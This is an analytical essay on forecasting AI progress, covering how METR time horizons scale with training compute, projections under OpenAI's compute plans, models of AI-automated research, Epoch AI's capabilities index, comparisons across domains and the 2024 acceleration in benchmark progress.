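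The points levelled off somewhat at the top, possibly because of how Meta trained its models. The 8-billion, 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 all used the same training text, so the ratio of data to parameters fell as the models grew. To adjust for this, the researchers used the Chinchilla formula to estimate each model's loss, then calculated the least compute that could have achieved it. With this measure of compute, the R-squared rose to 0.949.

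These results are good evidence that time horizons follow something close to a power law in training compute, at least for models like these. They are not evidence that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, because the test holds algorithms fixed. The researchers did not consider the test decisive, because it covers only two model families and shows some levelling off. Both families date from 2024, before reasoning models became common, and the elasticity could differ for models that rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

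There is a possible explanation for the power law. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe a task as a series of independent steps, all of which must succeed. If the chance of an error at each step is p, the number of steps that a model completes with probability q is approximately

n = −ln(q) ÷ p

With a 1% error rate per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. Halving the error rate doubles that length to about 138 steps. Since errors tend to fall as a power of training compute, the length of the tasks a model can complete should rise as a power of compute.

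This argument explains the shape of the relationship better than its steepness. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute under Chinchilla scaling. If steps fail independently, doubling the time horizon would also take about 90 times as much compute, whereas an elasticity of 0.454 implies only 4.6 times as much. The independence assumption may explain the gap, because an agent that notices a mistake can often fix it.

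### Projections under OpenAI's compute plan

To forecast time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues used the ratio of past growth rates:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

This formula doesn't require an estimate of ε or of algorithmic progress, so the wide interval for algorithmic growth does not affect the forecasts. The forecasts derive future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assume that compute per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and that growth after 2030 continues at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly.

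| Milestone | Delay relative to the trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | About 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |

The slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it starts. If the growth rate of time horizons halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the end of that year would arrive one year late, while one due at the end of 2031 would arrive four years late. For any given task length, the delay is also longer at 80% reliability than at 50%, because models reach 80% later.

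The first two rows also show how severe the assumed slowdown is. Going from one working week to one working month takes about two doublings, or 14 months on the old trend. The delay is about two years longer for the one-month milestone than for the one-week milestone, so those doublings take roughly three years in the projection. Projected time horizons therefore grow at a little over a third of their previous rate.

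Whitfill and colleagues described the scenario as primarily illustrative, and parts of it are already out of date. Time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than over the whole record. OpenAI has raised its projected compute spending through 2030 to about $750 billion, from about $600 billion earlier in 2026, according to OODA Loop (2026). The formula can still be used with a new compute path, but using the faster recent growth in time horizons would change both the ratio and the starting point.

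### Adding human researchers

Experimental compute is clearly not the only input to algorithmic progress, since people have to think of the experiments. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues replaced E in the Jones equation with a combination of compute and researcher labour L:

E^(1−α) × L^α

Here α is the share of research input that comes from labour. With this change, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency becomes

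g_A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × g_E + α × g_L]

If a fall in investment halved the growth of both compute and staff, the growth of time horizons would still halve. The researchers calculated that if only the growth of compute halved and hiring continued as before, the growth of time horizons would fall by about 45%, because labour would offset part of the effect. They used α = 0.67, λ/β = 0.95 and staff growth of 1.6x a year.

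The appendix appears to have swapped the shares of compute and labour. Its source for them is *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, in which Ho and Whitfill (2025) gave compute a share of 0.67 because they estimated that AI companies spent 59–75% of their research money on it. Labour's share should therefore be 0.33, which makes the reduction about 47%. Ho and Whitfill also reported faster growth in OpenAI's staff, about 2.3x a year, which brings the reduction back to 45%, so the result barely depends on which of these numbers is right.

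The argument depends much more on whether algorithms would improve without the company adding compute or staff. Ho and Whitfill obtained λ/β = 0.95 by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the combined growth of compute and staff at leading companies. This method credits all algorithmic progress to those two inputs. They acknowledge that it leaves out ideas from academic researchers and other fields, which companies can use without paying for the original experiments.

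At the opposite extreme, algorithms might improve at a fixed pace regardless of how much compute companies have, much as costs fall with time alone under Moore's law. Halving the growth of compute would then permanently reduce the growth of time horizons by 26%. The reduction ranges from 14% to 33% across the 95% interval for algorithmic progress, and it is smallest when algorithms account for most of the progress.

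| What algorithmic progress depends on | Fall in horizon growth when compute growth halves | New doubling time, if it was 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute only | 50% | 14 months |
| Compute and researchers, with hiring unchanged | 45–47% | 13 months |
| Neither, because algorithms improve at a fixed pace | 26% | 9 months |

It is therefore safer to conclude that capability depends on compute than that it grows in exact proportion to compute. Even if algorithms improved independently of compute, time horizons would grow more slowly because training runs would grow more slowly. Algorithms whose benefits depend on scale, such as the Transformer, would bring the result closer to the first row of the table.

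The model also has no separate term for inference compute, although Ord suggested that higher spending on inference may explain some of the growth in time horizons. If the tokens used per task grew along with training compute, the formula would count the resulting gain as an effect of training and experiments. A company short of compute might also have to limit how much its models reason, so the forecast could still be right, but for a different reason.

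### How companies divide their compute

If training and experimental compute grow at different rates, total R&D compute no longer gives the right answer. Whitfill and colleagues show that the formula for effective compute growth then needs a correction:

(s_E − (λ/β) × s_C) × (g_C − g_E)

Here s_E and s_C are the shares of R&D compute that go to experiments and training, respectively. The correction disappears if both kinds of compute grow equally fast, or if s_E equals (λ/β) × s_C. The researchers consider both conditions plausible.

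With λ/β near 0.94, the condition on shares requires training and experiments to use roughly equal amounts of R&D compute. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they assume that training uses only a tenth. They base this on Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending, which separates the final training runs of released models from the experimental runs that preceded them. With shares of one-tenth and nine-tenths, the first bracket is about 0.8 instead of 0.

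A forecast based on total R&D compute has a modest error unless training compute and experimental compute grow at very different rates. If training compute grew 5x a year and experimental compute 3.5x, the forecast would miss about a tenth of the growth in time horizons.

A sudden slowdown in compute growth would give companies a reason to change how they divide compute between training and experiments. A company that raised training's share of its R&D compute from a tenth to half could make its next training run five times larger without buying any chips. At an elasticity of 0.454, this would roughly double its model's time horizon. The company could do this only once, and it would have 44% less compute for experiments, so its algorithms would improve more slowly afterwards. Time horizons could therefore stay on trend for some months after total compute stopped growing, and measurements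 from those months would understate the link between compute and capability.

### Diminishing and increasing returns

The levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data could mean that the elasticity, ε, falls as compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues tested this by fitting a curve in which the elasticity is a constant multiplied by C^ρ, so that it stays the same if ρ is 0 and falls with compute if ρ is negative. Their estimate of ρ was negative, and the curve fitted somewhat better than the straight line, with an R-squared of 0.972. But an extra parameter always improves the fit to some degree, and the researchers described the evidence for a falling elasticity as weak.

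If elasticity falls, the slower compute growth in OpenAI's plan delays 50% reliability on one-week tasks by seven years, instead of the two years estimated with constant elasticity. A company then needs much more compute to reach each new milestone, so slower compute growth delays it longer. The delays from the constant-elasticity model are therefore minimum estimates if returns diminish and maximum estimates if returns increase.

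There is some evidence of diminishing returns on a different measure of ability. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) examines how many steps ahead two models learned to reason without writing the steps down. The number rose smoothly with training compute but curved below a straight line on logarithmic scales. In one run, going from 71 steps to 75 took about 42% of the compute. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and each curve follows a single model through training, so the result may not apply to successively larger agents that can write out their reasoning.

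The historical record, however, suggests that ε has not been falling. If it had been falling while compute grew steadily, growth in time horizons should have slowed unless algorithmic progress sped up enough to compensate, and that growth did not slow. The levelling off within the two families may therefore come from how their developers trained the largest versions, an effect the Chinchilla adjustment might not fully remove.

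Returns to compute could also increase. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) considers it a good argument that a system with fully general human abilities would have an infinite time horizon, because no task would be too long for it. Time horizons would then have to grow faster than exponentially at some point before such a system arrived. A finite increase in effective compute would produce an unlimited increase in the time horizon, which no power law allows. There is little data on when this faster growth might begin.

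### Software that speeds up its own progress

The strongest challenge to this argument is that AI systems might replace human AI researchers. The supply of research labour could then grow much faster than any company could hire people, and algorithmic progress might accelerate while compute stayed fixed. Whether this can happen depends on how well labour can substitute for the compute used in experiments.

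*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how readily companies replace one with the other as their relative costs change. A value above 1 means that plentiful labour can largely make up for scarce compute. A value of 0 means that research needs the two in fixed proportions, so extra labour is useless without more compute.

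The estimate was 2.58 when they counted all research compute, and −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0, when they counted experiments at the scale of frontier models. The first result contradicts the premise that compute is the only constraint on algorithmic progress, and the second supports it. Which result applies depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, which the data do not settle. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's similar admission that it knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other.

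An intermediate assumption is that labour can partly replace compute, with diminishing returns. In the equation with both inputs, doubling AI labour alone improves algorithms less than doubling both. Ho and Whitfill calculated that if labour has a third of the weight, the long-run returns to AI research fall by a factor of three. Using their central estimate, doubling AI labour alone would eventually multiply algorithmic efficiency by only about 2^0.32, a 25% increase. This is too little for progress to keep accelerating on fixed compute, though progress would still be faster than without AI labour.

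*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches a less restrictive conclusion. In this model, progress can accelerate on fixed compute if two conditions hold. AI systems must become able to do new research tasks quickly enough, or human work on the remaining tasks will limit progress. The compute needed to run each system must also fall quickly enough, or there will be too few systems to do the work. Both rates are judged against the growth of research effort, because ideas get harder to find.

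Tadepalli used Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress to work out how much of the growth in time horizons would remain if training compute stopped growing:

software's share = 1.27 ÷ (1.27 + ln 4.5) = 0.46

Training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year. The interval for algorithmic progress puts the share between 0.31 and 0.71. Across simulations that varied this and five other inputs, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli cautions that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs come from wide ranges of published estimates. The condition on running costs failed more often than the one on new tasks. In the central estimate, efficiency grew at a rate of 0.92, only slightly faster than research staff, at 0.86.

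Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so this result does not refute Whitfill and colleagues. The model leaves out the limits on experiments and training runs that make time horizons proportional to compute in Whitfill and colleagues' model. Tadepalli shows that a shortage of AI labour might not prevent an acceleration, but a shortage of experiments still could.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) includes both experimental compute and AI labour. Its author, Thomas Kwa, used a version of the Jones equation in which people concentrate on the tasks that AI can't yet do:

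research output = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

Here f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, C is compute, and α and ζ are the weights of labour and compute. When f reaches 99%, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour as it would without AI. If α is 0.2, research output is about 2.5 times as high for the same compute.

Kwa assumed that compute would grow 2.6x a year until 2029 and then increasingly slowly, yet the median simulation still reached 99% automation of AI research in 2032. Compute had most of the weight in the equation, and labour had between 12% and 35%. Kwa chose the parameters from other models and informal conversations, spent about 15 hours on the work, and started with efficiency growing 5x a year, whereas Whitfill and colleagues had estimated 3.5x. The simulations show that a slowdown in compute need not stop rapid progress if AI already does much of the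 research when the slowdown begins. An earlier slowdown, while people still did most of the work, would have an effect closer to what Whitfill and colleagues calculated.

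## Whether performance in different domains rises together

METR measures time horizons mainly on software tasks. A forecast of those horizons is more likely to apply to mathematics, science or office work if abilities in these domains are closely linked to software ability. Abilities should rise together if one driver, such as training compute, improves them all, but they might not if companies train models for each skill separately.

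### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks differ in difficulty, and testers run most models on only a few of them. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues describe the method behind the ECI, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

predicted score = σ(α × (C − D)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

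The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The predicted score is 50% when a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. When the questions are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, meaning that a small gain in ability raises the score a lot.

Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the researchers set the zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4's estimated ability is 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.60)), or 83%. GPT-5, with an estimated ability of 2.65, has a predicted score of 93%. The two scores are close because WinoGrande is too easy for both models. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2, the predicted scores would be 40% for GPT-4 and 66% for GPT-5.

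Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method can compare two models that share no benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they took. Suppose model X scores 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 0, and model Y scores 27% on one of difficulty 3, both with a slope of 1. Solving the formula for C gives X an ability of 1 and Y an ability of 2, so Y is the stronger model despite its lower score.

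The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the steady rise in frontier ability isn't built into it. The shape of the rise, however, depends on the choice of a logistic curve.

### Converting ability into time horizons

Ho and colleagues also tested whether ability on this scale predicts METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models in METR's data, and checked it on the rest. The result, in minutes, was

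time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 about 3 hours. Doubling the horizon takes only 0.19 units of ability (ln 2 ÷ 3.69), so small errors in ability lead to large errors in the horizon. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of one another, which corresponds to about a twofold difference in time horizon.

The line explained 85% of the variation in log time horizons (an R-squared of 0.85). Scores on GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath scores gave 0.97, higher than the combined scale, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R-squared, meaning it predicted worse than guessing the average every time. Oddly, a software benchmark predicted software time horizons worse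 than a mathematics benchmark did, most likely because the samples were small.

An R-squared of 0.85 is weaker evidence of a link than it appears, because newer models have both higher benchmark scores and longer time horizons. The correlation could be as spurious as the one Yule found. The evidence would be stronger if ability also predicted which of several models released in the same few months had the longest time horizon.

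The current index also makes the comparison partly circular. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists METR's time horizons as one of 59 benchmarks that feed into the ECI, so a long horizon itself helps raise a model's ECI. Anyone repeating the test would have to remove METR's results from the index first.

### The change to a Bayesian model

In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it calculates the ECI. The old method found the single set of abilities, difficulties and slopes that fitted best. The new method, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, uses the same formula for the predicted score but estimates a probability distribution for each of these values. A model's ECI is now the average of its distribution, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

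In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Álvarez and Barry (2026) say the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, an analyst can draw many random samples from the joint distribution and count how often one model's ability exceeds another's. The new method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, whereas the old one weighted errors of the same size equally across benchmarks. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near the extremes reveal little about a model's ability.

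Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 still define the scale, so their positions on it have no uncertainty. The intervals for other models show the uncertainty in their positions relative to these two.

The new method fits a logistic curve, which never reaches 100%, so Epoch AI changes any score above 99.9% to 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21 on the ECI scale, a score of 99.9% taken by itself would put a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would put it only 22 points above. A model's other scores limit this effect, but strong models have perfect or nearly perfect scores on many old benchmarks.

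A week after the ECI calculation changed, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra had scored 166 in September under the old method, so some of the eight-point difference may come from the new calculation.

### Whether there is a general ability

Both versions of the ECI assume, rather than test, that one number is enough to describe a model. They would give every model a single score even if mathematical and programming ability were unrelated, so the evidence for a general ability has to come from how well that score predicts individual results.

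It predicts benchmark scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues found an average R-squared of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Some of the remaining variation is noise, since testers often ran different models with different prompts and software.

Other researchers have estimated the number of dimensions from the data. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that captures the most variation between models, then a second combination that captures the most of what remains, and so on. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied it to publicly available models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) and found that three components accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first reflected general ability, and the other two emphasised reasoning and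 programming. Within a family of models, ability on these dimensions rose predictably with training compute.

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues used factor analysis to study the performance of 29 models on 27 tasks. They identified separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, and concluded that ability was not a single thing.

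Ho and colleagues report that Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed nearly the same data as they did and found that two components explained most of the variation. The first roughly matched Ho and colleagues' ability scale. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models tend to combine strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

A dominant first component does not show that improving one ability improves another. The invented scores below cover four models, two from each year.

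| Model | Year | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 30% | 40% |
| B | 2024 | 40% | 30% |
| C | 2026 | 70% | 80% |
| D | 2026 | 80% | 70% |

Across all four models, the correlation between mathematics and coding is 0.88, and the first principal component explains 94% of the variation. But within each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding, so the "general factor" here is only the difference between 2024 and 2026. Real models released together do tend to be good or bad at many things, especially when they differ greatly in size, but an analysis that mixes years will exaggerate how general their abilities are.

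The first component also depends on which benchmarks researchers include. Ho and colleagues thought their collection was probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning. They noted that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information. If the collection had many more tests of vision or physical skills, the first component could reflect a different general ability or explain less of the variation in scores.

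Scores on many benchmarks have risen together, and a single number summarises them well. These are findings, but the idea that one underlying ability causes the rise is an assumption.

### How much companies specialise

Ho and colleagues saw weak evidence in the errors of the single-scale predictions that Anthropic and Google were training for different skills. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a multimodal test, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

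Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* has since introduced a way to express these differences in ECI points. The method keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates a model's ability using only its scores in mathematics or software engineering. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

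*Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that nearly every generation of Claude has been better at software engineering than its general ECI would suggest. Claude's weakness in mathematics may be disappearing, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) reports the reverse pattern in OpenAI's model. Astra had a general ECI of 166, a mathematics ECI of 170 and a software ECI of 164. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general ECI, 164, but a higher software ECI, 167.

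These gaps are small compared with the pace of progress. The ECI frontier has risen about 14 points a year, so Astra's four-point lead in mathematics equals between three and four months of progress, and the six-point gap between its mathematics and software scores equals about five. Specialisation affects which company leads in a domain, but at this size it has little effect on when the frontier reaches a given level.

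Individual gaps may also partly reflect measurement error. For example, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval of 151.5 to 158.4. Claude's lead in software engineering is more credible than a single gap of this size because it has appeared in most generations.

Domain-specific scores cannot show whether mathematics has improved faster than software engineering, because Epoch AI puts every domain on a scale that rises at the same overall pace as the general ECI. If mathematical ability had grown twice as fast as other abilities, the method would fit steeper slopes to mathematics benchmarks and so convert a large improvement in mathematics into an ordinary number of ECI points. The scores can still show a one-off jump, or a family of models that goes from below average to above average in a domain.

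The same applies to the cybersecurity index, for which Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks because the general ECI contained almost none on the subject.

### METR's comparison across domains

Comparing growth rates requires a unit that means the same thing in every domain. Human working time is one candidate. Thomas Kwa used it in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which estimated time horizons from published results on nine benchmarks instead of running new tests. The analysis modelled success on a task as

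success rate = c + (1 − c) × σ(β × log₂(h ÷ t))

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon and c is the chance of guessing correctly on a multiple-choice question. The slope β measures how much harder longer tasks are. At METR's usual value of 0.6, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and a model succeeds on 23% of tasks four times as long as its horizon.

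When a benchmark had published results for separate groups of tasks, such as easy, medium and hard, Kwa could estimate both h and β. Otherwise, Kwa assumed β was 0.6 and found the h that reproduced the overall score. On METR's own tasks, the simpler method gave horizons within a factor of two of the original estimates, and usually within 25%.

| Domain | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
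|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Computer use (clicking and typing in ordinary programs and websites) | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | – | About 20 months |

METR's software tasks, with a doubling time of about four months, were in the middle of the first group. No domain's growth was clearly slower than exponential. Computer use had a horizon about 50 times shorter but was improving at a similar rate, which put it about two years behind. That delay fits the growth rates, since a 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or just under two years at four months each. *OSWorld* attributes 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks, so some of the gap may reflect a specific weakness rather than a general lack of ability.

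The similar growth rates are consistent with a common driver, but they depend on estimates of how long people take to do the tasks. For a mock version of the AIME mathematics exam, Kwa assumed that the longest question took five times as long as the shortest. If the true ratio were 25 to 1, the questions would be spread twice as widely on a logarithmic scale, so the same scores would imply roughly twice as many doublings. The doubling time would then be about six weeks instead of three months. Such errors could create differences between domains or hide them.

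Assuming the wrong β can also distort estimates of how fast time horizons grow. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, longer tasks are much harder for models than a β of 0.6 implies. Kwa used 0.6, which turned o4-mini's high overall score into a much longer time horizon than the detailed results supported and made the trend look too steep.

In some domains, time horizon isn't a useful measure. Models answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, probably because a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning. To see whether irrelevant footage was the reason, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 video questions. The model's success rate had little or no relationship even to the length of the segments needed for the answer. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether o1 could do it.

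The benchmarks also cover a narrow selection of work. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are almost absent. People may build benchmarks for skills they expect models to acquire soon, which would make progress look more uniform than it is. Self-driving was the only domain with data from real use, and it was also the slowest to improve.

### A test across domains

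Better evidence would come from treating each domain as a separate observation and asking what explains differences in growth. The simplest version is

growth in domain d = a + β × training effort + γ × ease of checking + error

Growth is how many times the time horizon doubles each year. Training effort is how much compute and money companies put into improving models in a domain. Ease of checking is the share of tasks that a program can grade reliably. This matters because reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, and a program can run tests on code far more easily than it can judge a manager's decision.

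If targeted training drives progress, β should be positive. If automatic checking makes that training more effective, γ should be positive too. A common driver predicts coefficients near zero and similar growth in every domain. But similar growth could also come from separate efforts that happened to be equally productive, so a stronger test has to follow the same domains through several periods:

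growth(d, t) = usual rate(d) + common change(t) + β × effort(d, t) + γ × checking(d) × RL compute(t) + error

The common change is the amount by which all domains speed up or slow down in period t. Ease of checking hardly changes from year to year, so its direct effect would be part of a domain's usual rate. Multiplying ease of checking by the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL) tests whether domains that are easy to check improve faster than others when companies do more RL.

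Suppose time horizons in three domains double twice a year, and companies then increase training compute and use most of the increase on software problems. The invented figures below show how many times a year the time horizon in each domain doubles afterwards.

| Domain | Before | Common driver | Targeted training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
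| Computer use | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Average growth rises in all three cases, so an index that combines the domains, like the ECI, would accelerate whichever explanation was right. Growth in the domains that companies did not target distinguishes the explanations.

METR's results cannot establish whether progress across domains has a common cause or comes from training targeted at each domain. Language models improved at similar rates in software and mathematics, but targeted training could also explain this, since work in both is easy to check and attracts a lot of effort. Computer use improved at a similar rate, which favours a common cause unless companies were also training heavily for it. Tesla's slow progress in self-driving is weak evidence for targeted training, because its driving system is a separate model with its own data and hardware, and a common cause of progress in language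 models would not necessarily affect it.

METR's comparison also covers too few domains. Excluding video, there are about five, because several of its benchmarks test the same skills. With five observations, the correlation between effort and growth would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and adding a second explanatory variable would raise that threshold.

Even the growth rates of well-studied domains are uncertain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were between one and four hours long, the range in which the frontier advanced during 2025. Errors for earlier models were about a factor of two in each direction. If the errors at the start and end of a year were independent, the number of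 doublings during that year would be uncertain by about 1.4, roughly half the growth in a typical year. Errors for models tested on the same tasks partly cancel, so the actual uncertainty should be somewhat lower.

Companies may also train hardest in domains where models are already improving quickly, which would make training look more effective than it is. Researchers could avoid this problem by training two copies of one model with equal compute, one on software problems and the other on mathematics, then testing both copies and the original in every domain. If the software-trained copy improved at mathematics nearly as much as the mathematics-trained one, progress in a few heavily trained domains could raise performance in the rest. If it did not, improvement in neglected domains would require training in those domains or a better underlying model.

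Without an experiment, researchers would need companies to disclose how they divide training compute and spending between domains. They would also need human completion times and task-by-task results for more benchmarks, with the same inference limits for every model. Most of all, they would need data on work that is hard to check automatically. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to score, so the tasks in existing data vary little in how easy they are to check, which is one of the two things the test is meant to measure.

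## The 2024 acceleration as a test of the link

During 2024, AI abilities began to improve faster on several measures. A change of pace like this is a better test of whether compute and ability are linked than years of steady growth. If compute drives ability, compute growth should also have sped up, at the same time or somewhat earlier.

### How Epoch AI tested for an acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third was an index of mathematical ability, built from models' answers to individual questions on several benchmarks. The fourth used WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure as functions of t, the time in years.

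| Curve | Formula | Progress it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line that changes at one date | A change of pace, if the data support it |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slowly rising pace |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steadily rising pace |
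| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Rising pace, depending on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace that multiplies each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Infinite ability at a finite date |

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later models. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later models. It then added the next model to the fitting data and measured the errors again, repeating this through the record. The main score was the typical error over the next six months, a period Epoch AI chose in advance.

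Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One version included only models that set a record on release. Another filled in the days between records with a straight line, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. Epoch AI then removed individual data points or blocks of them and checked whether a different curve then fit best. The main conclusions held across all these checks.

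Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures. Across those three, the best predictions came from fitting reasoning models separately, with a one-off jump followed by improvement two to three times as fast as that of other models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration and fitted a single straight line best. It allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not emphasised in recent training. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

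The three positive results are not fully independent. The mathematics index draws largely on Epoch AI's own benchmark results, which the ECI also uses, and the current ECI includes METR's time horizons. Most of the tasks are in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight, since nobody forecasting in June 2024 could have known where to divide the models. Several curves with a smoothly rising pace predicted nearly as well as the split. The choice between the split and a smooth curve matters for testing the link with compute, because a smooth acceleration has no starting date to compare with changes in investment or chip supply.

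### When progress sped up

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that progress at the ECI frontier sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. The ECI's pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, although scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The April speedup is hard to attribute to reasoning models, because OpenAI did not release the first of them until September.

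Part of the explanation may be statistical. Epoch AI's later analysis fits one line to ten record-setting non-reasoning models and another to thirteen reasoning models. When the first reasoning models came out, their line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, which is about nine months of progress at the older pace. The two lines cross in February 2024 if extended backwards. A single line with one bend cannot jump, so it has to bend before the first reasoning models came out to reach their higher level.

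However, non-reasoning models in the same dataset seem to have sped up too. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 almost a year later. Over the following year, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. A line through the nine records after GPT-4 rises about 11 points a year instead of 6. Compared with that line, reasoning models improved only about 1.3 times as fast.

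The slower figure therefore depends heavily on GPT-4, which lies about 3 points above the fitted line. The next five records lie below the line and the last four above it, so a straight line describes the period poorly. GPT-4 may have been unusually capable for its time, or its score, which has a 90% interval of 121 to 130, may be too high. Later non-reasoning models may also have benefited from some of the advances behind reasoning models, such as better training data. Progress was clearly faster after early 2024 than in the year before, but it is less clear that reasoning models caused the whole change.

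### Whether the inputs changed too

Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows 5x a year comes from a single trend since 2020, so it can't show whether the pace changed. Estimates for individual training runs allow a rough check. Compute grew about 4.5x a year from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-4 in 2023, and about 4x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4 in 2025. Three uncertain estimates can't rule out a modest change, but they don't suggest that compute growth sped up when progress in abilities did.

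The computing power of newly sold chips grew about 6x in 2023 and has grown only 2.5x a year since. If chip sales affect AI abilities after about a year, the 2023 surge could have contributed to the 2024 acceleration, but AI progress should then have slowed in 2025. Instead, the ECI frontier kept rising at a nearly constant rate until at least June 2026.

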